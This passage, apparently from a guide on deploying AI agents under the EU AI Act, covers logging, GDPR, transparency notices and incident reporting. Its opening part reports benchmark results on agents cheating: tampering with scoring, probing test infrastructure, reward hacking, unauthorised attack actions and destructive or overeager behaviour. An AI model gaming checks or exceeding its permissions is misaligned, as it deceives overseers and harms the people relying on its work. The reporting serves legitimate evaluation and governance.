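Public tests can suggest how common one kind of failure is. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

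The table combines figures from Gray Swan and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column applies the sampling formula, assuming the same rate in the deployer's own use.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Runs to review for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 |
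| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

A deployer choosing between products should take a gap between 0.8% and 62.8% seriously, but the rate in its own use may be quite different. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. A deployer whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating much more often than the average suggests.

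Instructions also change test results. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. But four models cheated more when told not to, and some cheating moved from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own infrastructure. A vendor's hidden instructions could similarly make an agent behave better or worse than the model did in Gray Swan's test.

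Different tests can give opposite impressions of closely related models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised attack actions more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The AISI simulations involved cybersecurity tasks, with the filters that normally block such actions switched off. They show that a newer model can behave worse in some respects, but not how the model would handle benefit claims.

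Agents also fail in ways other than cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users of agents reported in public posts. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking, the technical term for this kind of cheating. Nobody verified the reports, and people rarely post about agents that work well, so the percentages don't measure how often agents fail.

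The cheating rates are still relevant to serious work. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the worry that the same tendency may do more damage when the stakes are higher. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August that supports this worry, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A high cheating rate is therefore a good reason for the benefits office to reject a model, but a low rate does not replace the office's own tests.

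### Can an agent whose behaviour drifts comply at all?

An agent's behaviour can change after launch because the vendor updates the model, somebody connects a new tool or the agent's stored notes influence later cases. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot comply with the Act if nobody can trace such changes, and the Act's text gives this conclusion considerable support. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The provider must assess the system before launch and again after a substantial modification. A provider that cannot tell what has changed cannot show that the system still behaves as it did when assessed, or tell whether it needs a new assessment. The people overseeing the agent also learned its limits from instructions that may no longer be accurate.

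The Act expressly allows systems that continue to learn after launch, so their behaviour need not stay fixed. Changes that the provider planned and documented in its initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Act also does not require an explanation for every output. A provider could argue that regular measurements show consistent performance even if it cannot explain each variation.

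That argument works only if the measurements are frequent and large enough. If an agent fails in 0.5% of cases, a monthly sample of 150 will usually miss a doubling of the rate. Nannini and colleagues are therefore right about an agent that changes in ways its provider neither records nor measures. Their conclusion does not rule out an agent with a fixed model version, a log of changes to its tools and instructions, and a memory that the vendor clears after each case. Most causes of drift are traceable if the vendor records them.

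The essential requirements bind the provider, but the deployer has to notice when the agent no longer behaves as the instructions describe. The benefits office can rerun its 500 closed cases every month and after each update, and compare the results case by case. Suppose the new version gets 12 cases wrong that the old one got right, and corrects none of the old one's errors. If these changes were only random variation between runs, each would be equally likely to be for the better or for the worse, and the chance of all 12 being for the worse would be 1 in 4,096. The office should then stop using the new version until the vendor has explained the change.

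### Do deployers know enough to oversee an agent?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. In their view, rules that rely on providers to disclose information do not solve the problem of responsibility divided among many parties. They also consider the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

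Suppose the benefits agent starts asking applicants for more documents in April 2028. The office sees more letters and complaints. The vendor knows it reworded the agent's instructions in March, and the model company knows it updated the model the same week. Each has part of the explanation, but the caseworker who must decide whether to stop the agent knows the least about the technical changes.

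Article 13 of the AI Act already requires the instructions for use to describe the system's limits, known risks, oversight measures and planned changes, but a provider can disclose only what it knows. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that an agent's developer cannot foresee its intermediate actions, because the agent generates its path as it works. The exact sequence is unforeseeable, but the range of possible actions is much more foreseeable because it depends on the agent's tools and permissions. Osmond and Jego themselves recommend controlling access when they discuss British guidance on agents.

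The office can stop the agent without knowing why it changed. It can track the average number of letters per application, and a rise from 1.4 to 2.1 within a week would be good reason to pause the agent and investigate. But this works only for harm that appears in the office's figures. Applicants who give up may never complain, so the office would also have to count abandoned applications.

Osmond and Jego add that the division between provider and deployer stops working when a deployer takes an openly available model, builds an agent around it and connects it to a live database. They find no clear framework in the Act for assigning responsibility in such cases. This overstates the problem, because a city that built its own benefits agent this way and used it under its own name would be the provider. But the city would still lack the model company's knowledge, so the example supports Gardhouse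 and colleagues' point about information better than it supports the claim about responsibility.

Contracts can close part of the gap. The benefits office could require its vendor to announce any change to the model, tools or hidden instructions 30 days in advance and to keep the old version running until the office has rerun its closed cases on the new one. A single city may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause, but several cities buying the agent together would have a better chance.

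## Logs, records and notices

When the benefits agent starts asking applicants for more documents in April 2028, the office can trace the cause only if it knows which model and instructions the agent used each day. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require logs for the high-risk uses in Annex III. The GDPR already requires organisations to document how they process personal data, and the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act also already apply.

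### What a high-risk system must log

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically in logs throughout their lifetime. Under the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the system must be able to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. The logs must also support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring during use.

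The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, where they must record details such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. The provider of a benefits or recruitment agent has to work out which events are relevant with little help from the Act. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that Article 12 calls for "traceability" but that the Act's documentation and record-keeping rules never define the term or mention agents. A European logging standard is still in development.

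The provider builds the logging function. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

According to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), general-purpose monitoring software cannot satisfy these duties unless it was designed to provide legal evidence. This is stricter than the Act, which prescribes outcomes rather than architectures, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes. General-purpose software is enough if it logs the right events and keeps the records long enough. But many such tools mainly record response times and errors, while an authority will want to know who allowed a letter to be sent.

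### What a useful log entry contains

Suppose the benefits office requires a caseworker's approval whenever the agent wants to ask an applicant for documents a third time. An entry for one such request might look like this:

| What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Time and place in the case | 20 April 2028, 10:42:07; case 4417, step 31 |
| Request | The case system asked the agent to check whether the income evidence is complete |
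| Model and settings | Model version 4.2; instruction set 17, in use since 28 March |
| Tool called | Letter service, template "request for documents" |
| Data touched | Documents 3 and 4 (payslips for January and February); applicant's postal address |
| Permission used | "Write to applicant", with a key valid for this case for one hour |
| Result | Letter held for approval, as the third request in this case |
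| Human decision | Caseworker 12 rejected it at 11:05: "March payslip is already on file as document 6" |

The office can use the version numbers to check whether the extra letters began with instruction set 17. If the model changed in the same week, the log alone will not show which change caused the extra letters. The office would have to rerun closed cases with one change at a time, which it can do only if it knows exactly what the two changes were.

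The entry also links the caseworker's decision to a particular letter and the documents behind it. The evidence would be much weaker if separate files showed only that caseworker 12 clicked "reject" at 11:05 and that the system cancelled a letter a second later. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) distinguishes linked records from bare logs, which may satisfy part of the recording duty without showing that anyone could have overseen the decision effectively. Even a well-structured record is only evidence of oversight, so the caseworker still has to read the file.

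*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent developers also log reasoning traces, including which plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. These traces can help an investigator, but they need to be checked against independent records, as do the agent's own summaries.

The same document makes deployers responsible for protecting logs against tampering. At a minimum, the agent should have no permission to change or delete its own log. The office can also store in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which is a short code computed from that previous entry's text. If somebody later alters an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

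Logs are harder to use when several agents share a task. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that if one agent reads the payslips, another queries the registers and a third writes the letter, no single log captures the whole decision. Somebody has to join the logs to establish who authorised the letter and why. This is feasible if all three agents record the same case number and their clocks are synchronised, but it may be impossible if each vendor numbers its steps differently. The Singapore document gives this job to whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents, which is the office if it connected the agents itself.

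### Detailed logs and the GDPR

At 54,000 steps a month, the benefits agent produces at least 324,000 log entries in six months. If each entry contained copies of the documents the agent had read, the log would become a second archive of people's incomes, illnesses and family circumstances. Article 5 GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose and requires organisations to delete or anonymise it when they no longer need it.

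The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". The GDPR sets no fixed period for logs, so it does not clearly override the minimum. An office that let its system log entire documents and deleted them after 30 days might therefore breach Article 26(6). It is safer to leave unnecessary data out of the log from the start, which the office can do in several ways:

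- It can record references, such as "document 6", while the document itself stays in the case file under the file's own deletion rules.
- It can use case numbers and staff codes, and store the list that links them to names separately. The entries remain personal data, but a leak does less damage.
- It can filter free text. An entry could mention a medical certificate without the diagnosis, which a reasoning trace might otherwise repeat.
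- It can limit who may read the log, and record who does.

A log entry that only refers to document 6 no longer shows what the agent saw once the office deletes that document from the case file. The log and the documents it cites therefore need compatible deletion dates.

Six months may also be too short. If an applicant receives a refusal in April and a court hears the appeal in December, the office will need the entries from April. It could keep each case's log for six months or until the time for appeal has passed, whichever is later, and suspend deletion in disputed cases. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) treats a policy on retention and deletion as part of record-keeping. The office should also keep the system's deletion reports, because a policy alone does not prove that deletion took place.

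The electricity supplier's email agent is not high-risk, so no six-month minimum applies. Under the GDPR, the supplier cannot keep logs just because it might need them one day, so it has to justify its own retention period, for example by showing how long after a reply customers usually complain.

### Logs the deployer cannot reach

Most deployers rent their agents, and many of the logs are on the vendor's servers. Article 26(6) covers only logs under the deployer's control, and Article 19 places a matching duty on the provider for logs under its control. The Act does not define control. A deployer that can export log entries from a dashboard probably controls them, at least while the export function works, so it should not rely on the vendor to keep them.

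Neither article gives the deployer a right to see the logs the provider holds. Under Article 13(3)(f), the instructions for use must describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs, but a provider could meet that requirement by describing a poor export function. The company that supplies the language model may hold further logs. If it is not the provider of the high-risk system, Article 19 does not oblige it to keep them.

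The GDPR gives the deployer somewhat more leverage, and it applies now. A vendor that processes personal data on the deployer's behalf must help it answer people's requests for their data. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or delete the data, as the deployer chooses. These rights do not cover technical entries without personal data, such as a change of model version. The deployer should therefore make sure the contract gives it access to the full log, including after the contract ends.

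The deployer can also keep records that don't depend on the vendor. The benefits office's letter service records which letters went out, and the registers show which entries the agent opened. For the invoice agent, the mailbox and the bank's payment interface provide similar records. These records show what the agent did but not which instructions it was following, so the deployer still needs the vendor's log to explain a change in behaviour.

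### Other records to keep

**The register of processing.** Article 30 GDPR requires organisations to keep a written register of how they use personal data. It has an exemption for smaller organisations, but not for high-risk processing. The benefits office's entry for the agent would state:

- the purpose, and the contact details of the office and its data protection officer;
- the groups of people and the types of data, including the data in the logs;
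- the recipients, such as the vendor and the model company, and any transfer outside the EU;
- where possible, the deletion periods and a general description of the security measures.

The data protection authority can ask to see the register. If the office uses sensitive data to check the agent for bias under Article 4a of the AI Act, it must also explain why in the register.

**Evidence of accountability.** Article 5(2) GDPR requires the controller to demonstrate compliance with the data protection principles. For an agent, the evidence would include the data protection impact assessment, the vendor contract, test results and the reasons for the chosen deletion periods.

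**Training records.** Records of AI literacy training need not certify each person's competence, according to *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a summary of the amendments by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The results of any competence tests for overseers belong with these records.

**Registration by public authorities.** Before using a high-risk system listed in Annex III, a public authority must register itself in an EU database, select the system there and register its use. Under Article 26(8), the authority may not use a system that the provider has not registered, and must inform the provider or distributor. The benefits office should check the database before signing a contract. Systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally instead. Law enforcement, migration and border authorities use a section of the EU database that is closed to the public.

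It is not entirely clear when the registration duty in Article 49 and the right to an explanation in Article 86 start to apply. December 2027 is the more sensible reading, because both concern high-risk systems and the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk does not apply until then. No court has confirmed this. The AI Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 49 is in Section 5 and Article 86 is in a different chapter. On a literal reading, both have therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

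### Who must be told what

| Information | Who provides it | Who receives it | Binding from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high-risk system will be used at work (Article 26(7)) | The employer, before first use | Workers' representatives and affected workers | 2 December 2027 for Annex III |
| A high-risk system makes or assists decisions about people (Article 26(11)) | The deployer | The people concerned | 2 December 2027 |
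| An explanation of an individual decision (Article 86) | The deployer, on request | The person affected | Probably 2 December 2027 |
| People are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | The provider, through the system's design | Anyone who interacts with it | 2 August 2026 |
| A machine-readable mark on AI-generated content (Article 50(2)) | The provider | Anyone who checks the content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
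| Emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is in use (Article 50(3)) | The deployer | The people exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |
| AI generated or altered a deepfake or certain published text (Article 50(4)) | The deployer | The audience | 2 August 2026 |

**Workers.** If the electricity supplier wants an agent to assess staff for promotion, it must first inform the works council and the employees concerned. Article 26(7) does not require their consent, but national laws and collective agreements may give workers stronger rights. A dated notice and the minutes of the works council meeting would show that the supplier complied.

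It is less clear whether the benefits office's caseworkers are "subject to" an agent that assesses applicants. The office should inform them anyway, because the log records their decisions and the GDPR requires employers to tell staff how their personal data is used.

**People subject to decisions.** Article 26(11) also covers systems that only assist in a decision, so the benefits office must inform applicants even though a caseworker decides. The article does not prescribe a format or timing, but a notice on the application form would reach people before the agent opens their file. According to Recital 93, the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. The GDPR's information duties also apply, and the office can meet both sets of duties in one document.

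### Explaining a decision

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

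The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 is most useful where a person made the final decision with an agent's help.

An explanation from the benefits office might read: "An AI agent compared the income on your form with the employment register. It found a difference of €310 a month and passed your case to a caseworker. The caseworker refused your application because your average income over six months was above the limit." Giving an explanation is easier than arguing in court that the caseworker did not base the refusal on the agent's output. The agent selected which discrepancy to highlight, which weakens that argument.

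Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation. If an applicant asks in the eighth month and the office deleted the log after six, the office can still explain the caseworker's reasons but may no longer know what the agent contributed. It could avoid this by adding a short summary of the agent's role to the case file when the caseworker makes the decision.

### Article 50 and agents that deal with outsiders

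The electricity supplier's email agent writes to members of the public, so Article 50 matters to the supplier even though the agent is not high-risk. The vendor, as provider, has the duty to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. The supplier would have this duty if it had built the agent itself.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how this applies to agents. An agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence or negotiates contracts must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will interact with people should design it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. This includes contact with people who represent a company, so the invoice agent must identify itself to a supplier's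 bookkeeper. It need not do so in an exchange between two agents that no person is meant to see.

The guidelines' requirement to name the person behind the agent goes further than Article 50(1), which requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, so a vendor could challenge this requirement. The electricity supplier has little reason to, since customers need to know who is writing to them.

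The European Commission lists an AI label at the top of an email as one suitable way to give notice. An electricity supplier's agent could begin its emails with "This is an automated reply from an AI agent acting for your electricity supplier." Calling the agent an "assistant" is too vague, and a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually sufficient, but riskier settings, including complaints handling, are likely to need reminders. Vendors can omit the notice if it is obvious that the person is dealing with AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with almost no doubt. People's general awareness that chatbots exist is not enough to meet this condition.

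Article 50(1) requires no notice if an employee who is the customer's main contact properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it. This would apply to the supplier's complaint handling if the agent only drafts the replies. It is not enough that an employee could intervene.

The supplier can undermine the vendor's design, for example by removing the label and having the agent sign as "Julia from customer service". Article 50(1) places no duty on the supplier as deployer, but misleading customers this way could breach consumer law. The Commission holds the vendor, as provider, responsible for keeping people informed throughout the system's life, so the vendor has good reason to lock the label or forbid its removal.

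An agent's emails also need the machine-readable mark if they contain AI-generated text for people to read, unless an exception applies. Web requests, intermediate reasoning and messages that only other machines process do not need it. The vendor is responsible for the mark, and the supplier should check that its own mail system does not remove it.

The supplier's own duties under Article 50 depend on what it publishes. Announcements about power cuts that an agent writes for the website probably inform the public on a matter of public interest. If so, the supplier must disclose that AI generated them, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A superficial grammar check does not count as a review. The Commission also expects the supplier to make the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find.

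The exemption for older high-risk systems does not cover Article 50. A recruitment agent that came onto the market in May 2027 and interviews applicants by chat must therefore identify itself as AI, even though the high-risk rules do not yet apply to it.

### Where deployers' evidence is missing

Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, describes what deployers of high-risk systems often cannot produce. The opinion piece appeared on the website of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, before the EU agreed to postpone the high-risk rules. Sharma found five recurring gaps:

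- **Inventory:** teams name three or four AI systems, and then the personnel department mentions a screening tool in a pilot.
- **Classification:** people have opinions about whether a system is high-risk, but no approved note gives the reasons.
- **Human oversight:** the organisation shows an organisational chart instead of a named reviewer with the authority to intervene.
- **Monitoring and logs:** a retention policy exists, but nobody can show that it covers the AI system or knows how to retrieve its logs.
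- **Incidents:** there is no threshold for suspending the system, escalation route or form for recording what happened.

These findings come from one practitioner's work with about a dozen organisations over a year. Sharma does not report how many had each gap, and somebody who assesses organisations' readiness has an interest in finding them unprepared. The list is still useful because each gap is easy to check. Sharma recommends starting with the inventory, then documenting the classification and the named overseers, and finally testing whether logging and escalation work. Sharma also refers readers to 16 non-binding guides that Spain's AI supervisory agency published in December 2025.

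The benefits office could test its logs by choosing a letter the agent sent four months earlier. A colleague who did not set up the system would then look for the letter's log entry, the model version, the name of the person who approved it and the notice the applicant received. If this takes a week or requires a call to the vendor's engineers, the office should fix the problem before an applicant asks for an explanation.

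## Reporting serious incidents under the AI Act

The benefits office will need its logs most urgently when the agent has harmed somebody. If the agent is a high-risk system, the AI Act then requires the deployer to alert the provider and the authorities (Article 26(5)) and requires the provider to send a formal report (Article 73). The deployer's duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Published accounts differ on whether the provider's duty has already started.

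Both duties apply only to high-risk agents. If the electricity supplier's email agent sent every customer's bank details to a stranger, the supplier would not have to report it under these two articles, although the GDPR and NIS2 set their own reporting deadlines.

### Which harms make an incident serious

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published on 26 September 2025, interprets each of them. The examples in the last column apply this to agents.

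| Harm in Article 3(49) | How the Commission's draft interprets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Death or serious harm to health | Includes a hospital stay, a temporary loss of a bodily function, or a psychological illness that disrupts daily life | The grid agent disconnects a district, and a patient's ventilator stops at home |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Irreversible if, for example, a substation takes years to replace or nobody can restore essential records | The grid agent destroys such a substation; a six-hour power cut would not be enough |
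| (c) Infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference with Charter rights on a large scale | A recruitment agent rejects applicants because of their gender or ethnicity |
| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | Property is no longer usable for its purpose, and the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price; for the environment, extent, duration and reversibility matter | The grid agent's switching error ruins a factory's machines |

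The Act doesn't define "incident". The Commission's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour, so almost any mistake by an agent could qualify. The mistake is a serious incident only if it led to a listed harm. The definition requires the harm to have happened, although the law firm summary *How to report serious AI incidents* (OlarteMoure, 2025) suggests that it is enough if a system "may cause" it. Only the link between the system and the harm may still be uncertain when the provider reports.

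To test that link, the Commission asks whether the harm would have occurred in the same form without the incident. A person's decision in between does not break the link, for example when a doctor relies on an incorrect analysis of a scan or an employer considers only the applicants an AI system has let through. The same would apply to a caseworker who refuses benefits because the agent misread a payslip.

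The Commission excludes harm caused by users' own unexpected errors. The system must have been in use for its intended purpose, or in a way that amounts to reasonably foreseeable misuse. With an agent, this means separating what the user did from what the agent did. If the office gives the benefits agent an ordinary application and the agent writes to the applicant's landlord without being asked, the office has used it properly and any resulting harm can count. The case is less clear if a caseworker has given the agent an administrator's password, because the provider may argue that nobody could have expected this.

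### When a breach of fundamental rights law counts

Point (c) is the most difficult part of the definition because it lacks the word "serious", which points (a), (b) and (d) all contain. Read literally, it could cover a single letter that the benefits agent sends to the wrong address, since the letter discloses somebody's income and data protection is a fundamental right.

The Commission wants to avoid this result. It argues that Article 73 concerns only serious incidents, and that authorities would otherwise receive reports they need not act on. It also wants to align the Act's reporting with the OECD framework, whose definition of a serious AI incident requires a "serious" violation of rights.

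The wording of the Act supports a broader reading. The legislature used "serious" for the other harms but not in point (c), and the definition does not mention "large scale". The Commission's examples of indirect harm include one person being refused a loan because a credit system wrongly labelled them unreliable. That example illustrates causation rather than seriousness, but it is hard to reconcile with a requirement of large scale. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of undefined and vague terms in the definition.

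Excluding trivial breaches is sensible, but requiring a breach to be large in scale goes too far. An agent's error that causes the police to detain one innocent person is a more severe interference with rights than an error that sends a hundred letters late. A deployer should treat a severe individual case as potentially reportable, and briefly record its reasons when it decides that a breach is too minor to report.

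Suppose the vendor updates the benefits agent on 1 June 2028. Over the next ten days, the agent closes 70 applications as "incomplete", nearly all from people with foreign documents. EU law prohibits discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin in social protection, so this probably falls under point (c). Only a court could say definitively whether the law was broken, and the office may worry that a report will look like an admission that it broke the law. To avoid this, the office can report the 70 closures and the pattern as facts, and state that it has not finished its legal assessment.

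### Who must inform whom

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has identified a serious incident must immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. An importer brings a non-EU provider's system onto the EU market, and a distributor resells it. Article 26(5) does not require the deployer to wait for the provider's answer before contacting the others, so the benefits office could telephone the vendor and email the authority within the same hour.

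The deployer's notice can be short. The provider then investigates and sends the formal report to the authority in the member state where the incident occurred. If the provider does not know the location, under the Commission's draft it reports to the authority in the member state where the deployer has its place of business.

If the deployer can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer with the necessary changes. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the draft treats a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without a response. The office would then have to send the formal report and investigate an agent whose model and hidden instructions it cannot inspect. It could report what it knows and list the questions only the vendor can answer. To make this less likely, the office should ask for an incident contact who answers at weekends and test the phone number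 before launch.

The AI Omnibus requires providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office to report serious incidents to that office instead of the national authority (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). This mainly affects agents whose seller, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may be in Ireland even if the benefits office is in Portugal. The European Union left other deployers under national supervision, so the Portuguese office should still notify its own authority, which might not otherwise learn of the incident.

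The authority that receives a report must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission immediately. If the report concerns point (c), it must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

### The deadlines and what starts them

The time limits are in Article 73, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page reproduces.

| Event | When the provider must report | Latest date |
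|---|---|---|
| Any other serious incident | Immediately after establishing that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| A person's death | Immediately after establishing or suspecting a causal link | 10 days after becoming aware of it |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | Immediately | 2 days after becoming aware of it |

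The provider may not wait until the deadline just because the rules allow that much time. If the vendor confirms on the third day that its update caused the closures, it must report then. If necessary to meet the deadline, the provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later. The Commission recommends sending an initial incomplete report if nobody can yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible.

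A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The Commission applies the two-day limit to it only if it is also a serious incident, although Article 73(3) lists the two as alternatives. The benefits office would probably not know that the same update had closed applications in three other countries. Only the vendor can see that pattern, and it needs each office to report promptly to do so.

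The 15-day reporting period begins when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, which leaves some doubt about whose awareness counts. The mention of the deployer probably refers to one that reports because it cannot reach the provider. But an authority could also read it to mean that the provider's deadline starts running when the deployer learns of the incident. A deployer that waited a week before telling the provider would then use up almost half the provider's time.

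If a caseworker notices the pattern of closures at 9:30 on Monday 12 June 2028, the office should record that time, switch the agent off, and inform the vendor and the authority that morning. If the vendor has not answered within 24 hours, the office would have to take over the formal report under the draft guidance. Counting from the caseworker's discovery, the latest date for the report is 27 June, or 22 June if someone had died and 14 June if the two-day limit applied.

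The caseworker may only suspect a serious incident at first. The reporting duty in Article 26(5) applies when the deployer has "identified" a serious incident, which is a higher threshold than suspicion. However, the separate duty to warn of a risk and suspend use starts when the deployer has reason to consider that proper use may create a risk. The office should therefore contact the vendor as soon as it suspects serious harm, without first deciding which duty applies.

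### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule does not require their permission, so the provider can repair a dangerous fault the same day it informs them.

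The European Commission lists changes that could affect the evidence, including software updates and new settings in the components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. Some of these changes happen to agents in normal operation. The model company may replace the model overnight, the system may clear the agent's notes after each case, and old log entries may be deleted on schedule.

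The rule binds the provider, and also a deployer that takes over its duties. Other deployers have every reason to follow it, because they need the same evidence to explain what happened to the people affected. On 12 June, the benefits office should:

- stop the agent by withdrawing its access keys, without resetting or deleting it;
- suspend automatic deletion of logs, notes and documents for the period since the last update;
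- export the logs, the agent's notes and the records of its letter service, and store copies where the agent cannot change them;
- ask the vendor in writing to preserve the model version, hidden instructions and tool settings;
- rerun closed cases only on a separate copy, since running them on the original could change its stored notes.

The office must still help the 70 applicants. It can reopen their cases without destroying evidence if it keeps the original entries and records the corrections separately.

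### The draft form and the missing final guidance

The Commission published a draft reporting form with the guidance. According to OlarteMoure, the form has five sections, and the first three cover administrative information, the AI system and the incident. The first three rows of the table correspond to these sections, and the last two rows cover the investigation and corrective action required by Article 73(6). The provider normally completes the form, but it will need many of the facts from the deployer.

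| Subject | What the benefits office knows | What the vendor knows |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative information | Its contact details, when it noticed the pattern and whom it informed | Its own contact details and any earlier reports |
| The AI system | The product version shown in its log, the registers connected and the permissions granted | The model, the hidden instructions and the changes made on 1 June |
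| The incident | 70 closed applications, their dates, the people affected and the consequences so far | Whether other customers have the same problem |
| Cause and risk | The results of rerunning closed cases on a copy | Which change caused the closures and whether they could recur |
| Corrective action | Suspension, reopened cases and back payments | The repair and how the vendor tested it |

Deployers can prepare this information in their own format while they wait for the final form. Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025, but even the draft was almost eight weeks late. Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. By early December 2026, there was no sign that the Commission had adopted one. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still described the document as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation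 on artificial intelligence*, which it updated after the AI Omnibus.

The draft still has dots in brackets where the European Commission intended to add examples, including in the passage on preserving evidence. The Commission asked providers, deployers and others for practical cases and comments on the form in its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, which closed on 7 November 2025. The final version may therefore differ in detail. A deployer should date its incident procedure and check it again when the Commission publishes the final text.

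### Does Article 73 already apply?

Article 73 raises the same problem as the registration duty in Article 49. The AI Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk AI systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part. Providers would have to report incidents involving high-risk systems before the rules that define those systems apply. The deployer's duty in Article 26 does not raise this problem, because it is in Section 3 of Chapter III and was also postponed.

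The published readings differ:

- **Latvijas Banka** gives 2 December 2027 as the start of incident reporting for Annex III systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.
- **A policy tracker**, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, treats Article 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in most of the regulated products listed in Annex I.
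- **The law firm A&O Shearman** explains in A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that provisions which the AI Omnibus did not push back apply from 2 August 2026. Its list of key dates does not mention Article 73.
- **The Commission** announced in September 2025 that the reporting rules would apply from August 2026. But that announcement, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), predates the AI Omnibus, and the Commission does not appear to have published a reading since.

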